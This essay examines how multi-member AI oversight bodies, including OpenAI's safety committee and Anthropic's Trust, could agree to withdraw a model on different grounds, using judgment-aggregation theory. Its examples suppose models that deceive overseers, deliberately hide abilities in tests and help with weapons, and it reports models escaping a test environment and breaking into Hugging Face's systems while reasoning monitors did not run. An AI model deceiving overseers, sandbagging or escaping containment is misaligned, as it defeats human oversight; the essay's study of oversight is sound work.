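# When AI safety boards agree on an action but not on the reasons for it

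## Which bodies can stop an AI system, and how they decide

An AI oversight body is a board, committee or public authority that can stop a company from releasing an AI model or make it withdraw one from use. Most of these bodies have several members, who may vote for the same action for different reasons. This happens regularly among appeal court judges, and a field called judgment aggregation studies how to combine the yes-or-no judgments of a group's members into judgments of the group. The published documents behind the main AI oversight bodies barely address differences in members' reasons.

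Take a board of five that may withdraw a model, meaning take it out of use or stop its release, on either of two findings: that the model deceives its overseers, or that it gives serious help toward biological weapons. The members study the same evidence and come to these views:

| | Deceives its overseers? | Serious weapons help? | Withdraw? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
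| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Member 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Member 5 | No | No | No |
| Whole board | 2 to 3, fails | 2 to 3, fails | 4 to 1, passes |

Withdrawal passes comfortably, but separate votes on deception and weapons help would both fail. Members 1 to 4 each apply the board's rule correctly to what they believe about the model.

The *action* is what the board decides to do, in this case withdrawal. Lawyers would call it the outcome or the judgment. A *ground* is a finding that a member offers as a reason for the action, such as "the model deceives its overseers". A *shared reason* is a ground, or a set of grounds, that a majority of the whole board accepts as justifying the action. On this board a majority is three members, and neither ground has that much support. The four who vote for withdrawal are therefore a *split majority*, meaning a majority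 that agrees on the action when no single ground has majority support. Suppose member 1 writes an opinion that explains the withdrawal by deception. Member 3 might then write a separate opinion that supports the withdrawal because of weapons help. Courts call such an opinion a *concurrence*. Member 5, who opposes the action, would write a dissent.

### How the members' reasons can be related

The two grounds in the example, lying to overseers and answering dangerous questions about pathogens, are independent. A model can do either without the other, so settling one question does not settle the other.

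Grounds can also be nested, meaning that one is a narrower version of another. Suppose members 1 and 2 find that the model hides its abilities in every kind of safety test, while members 3 and 4 find only that it hides them in biology tests. The wider finding includes the narrower one, so all four members share the reason that the model hides its abilities in biology tests. The board could miss this because the members' opinions would read differently.

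A vote is harder to interpret when members' reasons contradict each other, because at most one can be true. Suppose a model scores badly on a test of medical knowledge. Members 1 and 2 think it failed on purpose to hide what it can do. Members 3 and 4 think it did its best and is too unreliable for the hospital work its developer sells it for. The board still votes 4 to 1 to withdraw the model, but at least two of the four are wrong about it, and nobody can tell which two from the vote.

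Real incidents can also give a board more than one possible reason to act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by members of the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, also describes failures by OpenAI. The company's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it, and the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations in question. A board deciding whether to halt those models could have based its decision on what the models did or on how poorly the company monitored them, and members could have accepted either reason without the other.

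### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a commercial company that the nonprofit controls. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the commitments OpenAI made when it restructured. Under it, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board may require measures against a risk "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI also promised the committee a contractual "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

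Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and the chief executive or a delegate makes the ordinary release decision, as the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). The committee sits above that process and does not make the ordinary release decision itself.

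The committee had four members in 2024, according to The Decoder: Zico Kolter, a machine-learning academic who chairs it, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he would also serve on it. The memorandum does not specify what majority the committee needs for its decisions, and it does not require anyone to record or publish the reasons for them. It cites a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024 as the source of the committee's authority. As of September 2026, neither that consent nor the contract containing the approval right was public. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the consent and the relevant wording of the contract. Either document might contain a voting rule or a duty to give reasons.

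If neither does, the default under Delaware corporate law, which governs the nonprofit, is that a committee acts by a majority of the members present at a meeting with a quorum. The members vote on a resolution to act, and the default does not require them to agree on the reasons for it.

The wording of the resolution could then matter a good deal. A committee of four that splits 2 to 2 on a motion to halt a release has not halted it, but the same split on a motion to approve the release withholds approval. The two members who vote against approval need not share a reason, or even state one. Which case applies to OpenAI's committee depends on how the unpublished contract defines the approval right.

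On safety and security questions, the memorandum says OpenAI's decision-makers may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of stockholders. Concern that a system deceives people or helps them make weapons would therefore count as a reason to stop it, but fear of losing customers would not. Outsiders can check that members kept to this limit only if someone recorded their reasons. The memorandum's closest requirement is that the commercial company publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain has urged OpenAI to use the first of these reports to disclose when and how the committee halted or delayed releases.

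### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust acts through the people it puts on the company's board. It holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The stock carries no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's description of the arrangement, says that the board, rather than the Trust, makes the "decisions of consequence". If the trustees wanted a model withdrawn, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them.

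Accounts differ on whether the Trust can do more than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says the Trust can block important decisions. Anthropic's description mentions only a right to be notified of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. That description is more specific, but it dates from the Trust's early days and the terms may have changed.

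The Trust has five seats. In late October 2026 four were occupied, one of them by Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report relaying TechCrunch. Trustees elect their own successors, but Anthropic's description does not say what majority is needed for that vote or for choosing directors, and it mentions no duty to give reasons. Such rules would naturally be in the trust agreement, which was not public as of 7 October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the user loops. The post adds that the agreement might soon become public through Anthropic's stock market listing.

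Under one rule, reported by 凤凰网, the trustees' reasons for removing a director can affect who decides. The rule covers the "designated" directors, the four whom the Trust elects. If the trustees remove one of them without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and send the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Suppose three of the four trustees want to remove a designated director, two for misconduct and the third over a disagreement about a model. A majority supports removal, but only two of the four trustees allege misconduct, so whether the employees could get a vote would depend on which ground counts as the Trust's.

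The directors, at least, have a rule for ties. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, as loops described it shortly before the listing, provides for seven directors and lets the chief executive break a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. One of the Trust's four seats was vacant at the time, which left three directors whom the Trust had chosen and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If those six had split evenly on withdrawing a model, Amodei would have decided whether to withdraw it. His casting vote would not have resolved any disagreement about the reasons, because it would only have added one more vote for or against withdrawal.

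Such a question might not reach the board at all. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee. Its two members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story. The story does not describe the committee's powers.

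### Government departments

By mid-July 2026 the US government had twice intervened to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, through a June order, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* attributes both interventions to cybersecurity fears and calls them improvised regulation. The article names no official who made either decision and mentions no vote.

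American departments rarely decide by vote. An order generally needs only the signature of the secretary, or of an official to whom the secretary has delegated the power, so there is no majority that could split over the reasons. The advisers and agencies the secretary consults may still disagree about them. One may want the order because the model can break into computer networks and another because it helps with weapons, and the secretary can sign without choosing between them. By contrast, a regulatory commission such as the Securities and Exchange Commission decides by a vote of its commissioners, so the five-member example could arise there exactly as in the table.

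### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

The body most likely to face this problem in its pure form has no written rules yet. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed on 14 July 2026 that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the industry would probably provide most of the money.

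At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved sound, developers could offer a frontier model in the US market only if it passed them, so the body would in effect hold a veto. The tests Hassabis lists include ones for biological threats and signs of deception, the same two concerns as in the five-member example. He does not say whether the board or the technical staff would vote on a model, or what majority it would need to pass. He also does not explain how results on separate tests would combine into one pass or fail, or whether the body would have to give reasons.

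Commentators have mostly focused on problems other than voting rules and stated reasons. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, lists five open questions about a body of this kind: its independence, its handling of national security, its legitimacy, its access to models and talent, and the weakness of current measurement. But the paper also recommends tiered disclosure, which would affect the reasons a board can publish. Ratings would be public, some findings would go only to the company, and details of what a model can do would be classified. In the five-member example, members 3 and 4 might then have to keep the details of their weapons finding secret, while members 1 and 2 could publish theirs on deception. A reader of the public record could easily mistake deception for the board's shared reason, although only two members accepted it.

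The choice of institution affects how often a majority could agree on an action but split on the reasons. According to Axios, Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release from the first day, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A single administrator heads the aviation agency, while FINRA and the atomic energy agency have boards. An agency on Amodei's model could therefore avoid such splits at the top, but it would leave the decision to one person.

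None of these plans was settled when it was published. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to launch his standards body by the end of 2026. In July the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA, as Nguyen and colleagues note. By September, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing an industry-wide safety body of their own, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New Safety Body* (2026).

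### Published decisions

The California memorandum, Anthropic's description of its Trust and Not For Private Gain's review of OpenAI's record contain no example in which decision-makers agreed to withdraw an AI system for different reasons. Two better-known boards do not provide one either. OpenAI's board acted against a person rather than a model when it dismissed Altman in 2023, and Meta's Oversight Board publishes its reasoning but rules on social-media content.

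Instead, there are a few lines of testimony that Kolter gave in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for information or more data had held up releases on many other occasions, and that he recalled no pushback when it used its authority. The campaign counts this as evidence that the power is real, but notes that little is known about when and why the committee used it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the members shared a single reason each time or were divided like the board in the table.

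## How a majority can back an action when no ground has a majority

Appeal court judges usually publish opinions under their own names, so outsiders can see when a majority agrees on a result for different reasons. In an early example from *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) imagined a convicted defendant who appeals on the grounds that his confession was coerced and that jury selection was discriminatory. Either ground would be enough to overturn the conviction. One judge accepts only the complaint about the confession, another only the one about the jury, and the third rejects both. Two of the three judges therefore think the trial was unfair. But if the court votes on each complaint separately, both fail by 2 to 1 and the conviction stands.

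Kornhauser and Sager found that result unfair because each of the two judges would have overturned the conviction if sitting alone. The judges' disagreement about what had gone wrong seemed a poor reason to keep the man in prison. Kornhauser and Sager also saw some value in voting on each complaint, because this helps a court treat similar complaints alike.

### The doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma

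Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993) made the problem famous with an example about a contract. Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, he is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

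The court can count these opinions in two ways. In an *action vote*, the judges vote only on what to do, and the defendant wins 2 to 1. In a *ground-by-ground vote*, they vote on each ground, and a rule determines the action from the results. The court then finds that there was a contract and that he broke it, so he loses. Scholars call these the conclusion-based and premise-based procedures. Kornhauser and Sager use the term *doctrinal paradox* for cases where the two give opposite results from the same opinions. They suggested that the judges should then vote on which method to use.

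Mongin's *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* (2012) traces the name "doctrinal paradox" to a 1992 article by Kornhauser and denies that the paradox appears in the 1986 paper. However, the criminal appeal at the end of the 1986 paper has the same structure as the contract case, except that the appeal needs only one ground and the contract claim needs both.

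In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that the problem could arise in almost any group that decides on the basis of reasons, and renamed it the *discursive dilemma*. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) mention promotion committees, trusts, public agencies and political parties. They also describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The employees agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. Every condition therefore passes 2 to 1, so voting on each condition separately would commit the group to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

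Pettit's version also focuses on a contradiction in what the group believes rather than on the clash between two methods. In the opening example, two members of the five-member AI board found only deception, two found only serious weapons help, and one found neither. By majority, this board holds that the model does not deceive its overseers and that it gives no serious weapons help. It also holds that a model should be withdrawn if and only if it does one of these things, and that this model should be withdrawn. These four statements cannot all be true, and no member believes all of them.

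Mongin objects that this treats the rule connecting grounds to action as one more statement for the group to vote on. Judges vote on whether a breach occurred, but they apply contract law without voting on it. Whether the objection matters for an AI board depends on its charter. If the charter says that either finding is enough, the members only have to apply that rule. If it doesn't specify a rule, they might disagree about what the rule should be as well as about the model.

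Some groups can safely ignore their members' reasons. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) describes three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia prefers the bistro for its food. Jane thinks the rib restaurant has better food but prefers the bistro because it is round the corner. Lisa prefers the rib restaurant for its food. Patricia and Lisa agree that quality should decide, and Jane and Lisa agree that the rib restaurant has the better food, so voting on reasons would send all three there. Kornhauser and Sager think it obvious that the friends should go to the bistro, which two of them prefer.

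Their explanation rests on the distinction between preferences and judgments in their 1986 paper. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is wrong, but if they disagree about which is healthier, at least one of them is. The friends' choice of restaurant combines preferences, whereas a finding that a model deceives its overseers is a judgment, so if two board members disagree about it, one of them is wrong. An AI board therefore has more reason than the friends to ask why its members voted as they did, even if we reject Pettit's further view that groups ought to reason as a single person would.

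### How the rule changes the direction of the conflict

The board in the opening example follows an *either-ground rule*, under which any one of several grounds is enough to justify the action. It would withdraw the model if members voted on the action itself, but keep it in use if they voted on each ground separately.

Now suppose that another board follows a *both-grounds rule*, under which every listed ground must hold before it acts. It may withdraw a model only if the model has a dangerous capability and the company's safeguards are inadequate. Such a rule makes sense if good safeguards can make a dangerous model acceptable, and if weak safeguards do little harm on a model that cannot do much. The members' opinions are these:

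| | Dangerous capability? | Inadequate safeguards? | Withdraw? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Whole board | 3 to 2, passes | 3 to 2, passes | 1 to 4, fails |

If it voted ground by ground, the board would now withdraw a model that four of its five members want to keep in use. Whether voting on grounds is cautious or permissive therefore depends on the rule. It can block a withdrawal that most members want under the either-ground rule, and force one that most oppose under the both-grounds rule.

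Requiring the majority to share a reason has a different effect if the board still decides by voting on the action. Under the either-ground rule, it makes withdrawal harder, because four votes are no longer enough if they rest on different grounds. Under the both-grounds rule, it changes nothing, because anyone who votes to withdraw must accept both grounds, so a majority for withdrawal always shares a reason. The split in the table is among the members who want to keep the model. Two think the safeguards are adequate, and the other two see no dangerous capability.

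Each rule can be restated as the other. "Withdraw the model if it deceives its overseers or gives serious weapons help" means the same as "keep the model only if it does neither". List and Pettit point out that negating the propositions always turns a conflict under one kind of rule into a conflict under the other. People drafting a charter could easily miss this. If the standards body that Hassabis proposed required a model to pass every test, its rule for releasing models would be a both-grounds rule and its rule for refusing them would be an either-ground rule. A board that voted test by test on the model in the opening example would clear it on both tests and release it, although four members think it failed one.

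The number of grounds limits how many members can back an action when no ground has a majority. On a board of five with two grounds, each ground can have at most two supporters, so at most four members can back the action. With a third ground, all five can. If two members objected to the model's deception, two to its help with weapons and one to its skill at breaking into computer networks, the board would vote unanimously to withdraw it, though no ground would have more than two votes. Mongin gives the smallest such case, in which three members each accept a different one of three grounds.

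### Why another way of counting votes does not solve the problem

List and Pettit asked whether some procedure other than majority voting could avoid the contradiction. They proved that no procedure can meet three conditions and also always give the group a rational set of judgments.

The conditions on the procedure are:

- Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of opinions, provided that each member's own opinions are rational.
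- Anonymity: it gives the same result if members swap opinions with each other, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

A group's set of judgments counts as rational if it is complete, consistent and deductively closed. It is complete if, for each proposition under discussion, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation, consistent if the group never accepts both, and deductively closed if the group accepts every proposition under discussion that follows from others it has accepted.

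Three members are enough to show the proof. Let them consider the grounds from the both-grounds example, together with the claim that both hold and the denial of that claim:

| | Dangerous capability | Inadequate safeguards | Both hold | Not both hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

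Universal domain requires the procedure to handle this case, since each member's opinions are rational. Anonymity means it cannot matter which two members support a proposition. Systematicity means two supporters must have the same effect for every proposition. "Dangerous capability", "inadequate safeguards" and "not both hold" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none.

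Suppose the group accepts "dangerous capability", "inadequate safeguards" and "not both hold". The first two together imply that both hold, which contradicts the third.

Suppose instead that the group accepts none of the propositions with two supporters. Its judgments must be complete, and it has not accepted "not both hold", so it must accept "both hold". But if both hold, the model has a dangerous capability, which the group has not accepted, so its judgments are not deductively closed. Both ways of treating propositions with two supporters fail, so no procedure meets all the conditions.

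The argument extends to five members if one new member accepts both grounds and the other accepts neither. Each of the three propositions gains one supporter, and the same reasoning applies with three supporters. Adding more such pairs extends it to any larger odd number. On a board with an even number of members, the conditions fail when a proposition and its negation tie. Boards often treat a tied motion as defeated, but this breaks systematicity, because half the votes are then enough to defeat a motion but not to pass it.

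The proof does not depend on the threshold being a majority. If the three-member board required unanimity, two supporters would not be enough, and the board would be in the second case, with no view on either ground.

A board can still avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. Most would probably start with systematicity, which requires a procedure to treat the grounds and the action alike. A ground-by-ground vote gives it up by counting votes on the grounds and deriving the action from them, and an action vote does so by ignoring what majorities think of the grounds. Mongin argues that there is little reason to keep systematicity anyway, because the grounds are reasons for the action and not the other way around.

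Later theorems therefore use a weaker condition called independence. The group's judgment on a proposition must still depend only on members' judgments on that proposition, but one proposition may need more votes than another. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) presents one such theorem, which Mongin regards as the field's central achievement. It applies when a group judges an action, two grounds for it, and the rule connecting them. If the procedure satisfies independence, accepts whatever every member accepts, and always yields complete and consistent judgments, a single member dictates all the results.

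Setting different thresholds for grounds and actions does not help much. Suppose the board in the opening example needs only two of its five votes to establish a ground, but still needs three to withdraw a model. Both grounds now pass, so the board has established reasons for its 4 to 1 vote to withdraw. But if two members find that another model deceives its overseers and the other three find nothing wrong with it, the board would officially find deception and refuse to withdraw the model, contrary to its own rule.

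The findings and the action always match if the charter fixes the either-ground rule, so that members cannot vote on it, and requires only one vote to establish a ground and one vote to withdraw a model. Any single member could then withdraw any model, which few companies would accept.

List and Pettit also consider giving up anonymity, for example by letting one person decide whenever the majority judgments conflict. Another option is to give up completeness and require a large majority for every finding. Suppose the board votes on three propositions: deception, weapons help and withdrawal. If each judgment it adopts has more than two-thirds support, then fewer than a third of the members reject each one, so at least one member accepts them all. That member's opinions are consistent, so the board's judgments are too.

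On a board of five, this means four votes. The board in the opening example would withdraw the model by 4 to 1 but make no finding about deception or weapons help, because only three members reject each. The board would avoid contradicting itself, but the company would not learn from its findings what to fix. The charter would also have to specify what happens to the model after a 3 to 2 vote, which would settle nothing.

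### How often the conflict would arise

In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2001) calculated the chance of a conflict, assuming that members form their opinions independently. With two grounds, each member can accept both, only the first, only the second, or neither. In the simplest case, all four are equally likely.

Three members then have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations of opinions. Under the either-ground rule, a conflict requires one member who accepts only deception, one who accepts only weapons help and one who accepts neither. There are six ways to assign these opinions to the three members, so the probability of a conflict is 6/64, or 9.4%.

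Five members can accept or reject the two grounds, deception and weapons help, in 1,024 combinations. A majority rejects deception in half of them and independently rejects weapons help in half, so both grounds fail in a quarter, or 256. In 106 of these, at least three members reject both grounds and would also vote against withdrawal, so there is no conflict. In the other 150, or 14.6% of all combinations, withdrawal passes although neither ground has a majority. The vote is 4 to 1 in 30 of these, as in the opening example, and only 3 to 2 in the other 120.

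List's table gives a matching 0.0938 for three members. It has no entry for five, but his conditions for a conflict produce the same 150 combinations. As the board grows, the chance that neither ground gets a majority stays at a quarter. But only about a quarter of the members reject both grounds, so they become very unlikely to form a majority, and the probability of a conflict tends to 25%. All these figures also hold for the both-grounds rule, because it is the mirror image.

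The assumption of equal chances matters a lot. The table below compares it with two other cases from List's paper, restated for the either-ground rule. The figures for five members come from applying his conditions.

| Chance that a member accepts neither / only deception / only weapons help / both | 3 members | 5 members | 11 members | 1,001 members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9.4% | 14.6% | 21.6% | 25% |
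| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13.2% | 20.8% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 21.6% | 35.9% | 61.9% | Almost 100% |

In very large groups, small changes in members' opinions can push the probability of conflict to almost zero or almost one. An AI board is more likely to have three to eleven members, and at that size conflict is neither negligible nor certain in any of these cases.

Strong evidence makes a conflict between the vote on an action and the votes on its grounds much rarer. If each of five members has a 90% chance of accepting that the model deceives its overseers, a majority will reject that ground less than 1% of the time, so the conflict cannot happen more often than that, whatever the members think about weapons. The risk is greater when the evidence on every ground is doubtful. Suppose a model is harmless and each member has a 60% chance of judging each ground correctly.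 Each member then has only a 36% chance of clearing the model on both grounds, and five members would face a conflict about 21% of the time.

More grounds make the problem worse. When the model is harmless and the board is large, the conflict becomes rare only if members are right on each ground more than about 71% of the time with two grounds, or about 93% with ten. A body that tests models for many separate dangers could often find that most members object to something, even though a majority clears the model on each test.

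Real members do not form their opinions independently either. They read the same test results and talk to each other, which may lead them to the same ground. Recruitment can instead divide them. If a board appoints two specialists in biological weapons and two in deceptive AI, and each most readily sees the danger they know best, the board could easily split as in the opening example. Without published votes from AI boards, nobody can say which effect is stronger, so List's figures are best read as showing what would follow from certain patterns of opinion.

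### When the conflict disappears

Members can disagree about almost everything and still avoid the conflict if their disagreement follows a simple enough pattern. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls this pattern *unidimensional alignment*. It means that the members can be lined up in a single order so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The dividing point can differ from one proposition to the next.

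Here is a board that meets the condition, with its members in order from the most to the least worried about the model:

| | Member A | Member B | Member C | Member D | Member E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceives its overseers? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Serious weapons help? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Withdraw? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Member C, in the middle, is on the winning side of every vote. The same is true of the middle member of any aligned board with an odd number of members, because a majority starts from one end of the line and includes more than half of it. The board's majority judgments are therefore exactly that member's judgments, and they are consistent because hers are. Here the board finds deception, rejects the claim of weapons help and withdraws the model, with deception as its shared reason. With an even number of members, two people share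 the middle, and the board is tied wherever they disagree.

No such line exists for the board in the opening example. The two members who found only deception would have to stand at one end and the two who found only weapons help at the other, with the member who found neither in the middle. The four votes for withdrawal would then come from both ends, with the only vote against between them.

Members are easy to line up when the grounds are nested. Those who accept the wider finding go at one end, those who accept only the narrower one go in the middle, and those who accept neither go at the other end. Independent grounds, such as deception and help with weapons, don't guarantee this kind of order. Members might still line up if they differed mainly in how much evidence they required before calling any model dangerous, and all found the evidence stronger on the same ground.

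Alignment prevents the conflict, but a board can also avoid the conflict without it. Suppose three members find only deception, one finds only weapons help and one finds neither. They cannot form a suitable line, for the same reason as in the opening example, but deception still passes by 3 to 2 and withdrawal by 4 to 1, so the board has a shared reason. List and Pettit mention that discussion could bring members' opinions closer together, but are cautious about whether it works. It would be enough for the members to agree on what they are disagreeing about, such as how much evidence of danger should count as proof, even if they still disagreed about the model.

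## Voting on the action or on each ground

A board can stop its votes from contradicting each other by deciding which votes count. For a vote on the action, the chair needs to put only one motion to the members, such as "withdraw the model". Members may give their reasons afterwards, but the board as a whole makes no findings about the model.

A ground-by-ground vote needs more preparation, because someone has to list the grounds beforehand and the charter has to specify how they combine. After the votes, the chair applies that rule to the results, and nobody votes on withdrawal itself.

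Under Kornhauser and Sager's proposal, judges choose between the two voting methods only when the choice would affect the outcome. The judges first state their views on each ground and on the action. In most cases, Kornhauser and Sager note, both ways of counting those views give the same result. If the results differ, the judges argue about which method should govern and vote on that, and the winning method decides the case. But Kornhauser and Sager admitted that they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" in such cases, as quoted in *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010).

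One weakness of a vote on procedure is that by this stage everyone can see which result each method will produce. Members 1 to 4 of the AI board want the model withdrawn, and only a vote on the action will achieve that. If they choose the method for its result, they win the vote on procedure by 4 to 1 and the model is withdrawn. The vote on procedure therefore changes the outcome only if enough members care more about the method than about what happens to the model.

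A board could avoid this by choosing its method before it has a case, which courts often haven't done. Chilton and Tingley (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox & International Law*, compared the official decision rules of permanent international courts and found no settled procedure for a case with two justifiable results. They urge the designers of new courts to weigh a fixed method against a flexible one, but don't recommend one answer for every court.

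### The argument among lawyers

In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), the US Supreme Court considered a law that let residents of Washington, D.C., sue citizens of the states in federal court. Two justices thought the law valid because the District of Columbia counts as a state for this purpose. Three thought it valid because Congress has special power to legislate for the District. The other four rejected both arguments. The Court upheld the law 5 to 4, although the justices rejected the first argument 7 to 2 and the second 6 to 3.

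David Post and Steven Salop named their article *Rowing Against the Tidewater* (1992) after this case. They argued that appeal courts should vote on each issue, because such courts exist partly to tell lower courts and future litigants what the law is. A majority view on each issue gives them something to follow. In *Tidewater*, they learned that the law was valid but got no majority explanation of why.

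John Rogers replied in 1996 that this would be a radical change. Under issue voting, a judge may have to support a result that she believes the law forbids. Something like this happened in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), where the conviction had to be overturned if the defendant's confession was coerced and its use at trial was not harmless. Five justices found coercion, and a different five found that using the confession had not been harmless. Justice Kennedy saw no coercion and so would have upheld the conviction. But he accepted the majority's finding of coercion, found that using the confession had not been harmless, and voted to overturn. If the justices had followed only their own views, five of the nine would have upheld the conviction.

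Rogers thinks Kennedy voted against his own understanding of the law. A supporter of issue voting could say that Kennedy treated a lost vote as settled, as members of a group should. Chilton and Tingley quote Rogers's estimate that the method of counting votes could have changed the result in well over a hundred cases, and would certainly have done so in twenty or thirty at the Supreme Court.

The result of voting on each ground can also depend on how the grounds are divided. Suppose two members of an AI board think a model deceives its safety testers, a third thinks it deceives ordinary users, and the other two find no deception. If the list of grounds contains "the model deceives people", that ground passes by 3 to 2. If the list separates testers from users, both grounds fail. Whoever drafts the list could therefore decide the case. Voting on the action avoids this problem. *More votes,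 more irrationality* (2019) also defends voting on the outcome, against much of the scholarship, but for a different, pragmatist reason.

Post and Salop's argument about guidance is weaker for an AI board that rules on one company's models a few times a year than for a court that guides thousands of lower judges, though the company still needs to know what to fix.

### Which procedure is right more often

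If there is a fact about whether a model deceives its overseers, we can compare how often each procedure reaches the correct action. For example, a board might have five members, each with a 70% chance of judging each ground correctly. We assume that their errors are independent between members and between the two grounds, and that the board follows the either-ground rule.

Suppose first that the model is harmless. A member votes to keep it only if she is right about both grounds, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. She therefore votes to withdraw it with probability 0.51. The chance that at least three of the five do so is:

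10 × 0.51³ × 0.49² + 5 × 0.51⁴ × 0.49 + 0.51⁵ = 0.3185 + 0.1657 + 0.0345 = 0.5187

The terms cover exactly three, exactly four and all five members. With an action vote, the board wrongly withdraws the model about 52% of the time, slightly more often than if it tossed a coin.

In a ground-by-ground vote, at least three members must make the same mistake about the same ground. For either ground, the chance is:

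10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.1323 + 0.0284 + 0.0024 = 0.1631

The board therefore clears the model on any given ground with probability 0.8369 and on both grounds with probability 0.8369² = 0.7004, so it wrongly withdraws the model about 30% of the time.

Now suppose the model deceives its overseers but gives no serious weapons help. A member votes to keep it only if she misses the deception and correctly dismisses the weapons concern, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. At least three of the five members vote to keep it about 6.6% of the time. In a ground-by-ground vote, the board keeps the model if a majority misses the deception and a majority dismisses the weapons concern, which has probability 0.1631 × 0.8369, or about 13.6%.

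| What is true of the model | Error | Action vote | Ground-by-ground vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither ground holds | Wrongly withdrawn | 51.9% | 30.0% |
| Exactly one ground holds | Wrongly kept | 6.6% | 13.6% |
| Both grounds hold | Wrongly kept | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The action vote is more likely to withdraw the model in every row because any three members who accept the same ground will also vote to withdraw. An action vote therefore withdraws every model that a ground-by-ground vote would, and some others. *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* proves that this relation holds only for either-ground rules, and that the reverse, where a ground-by-ground vote withdraws every model that an action vote would, holds only for both-grounds rules.

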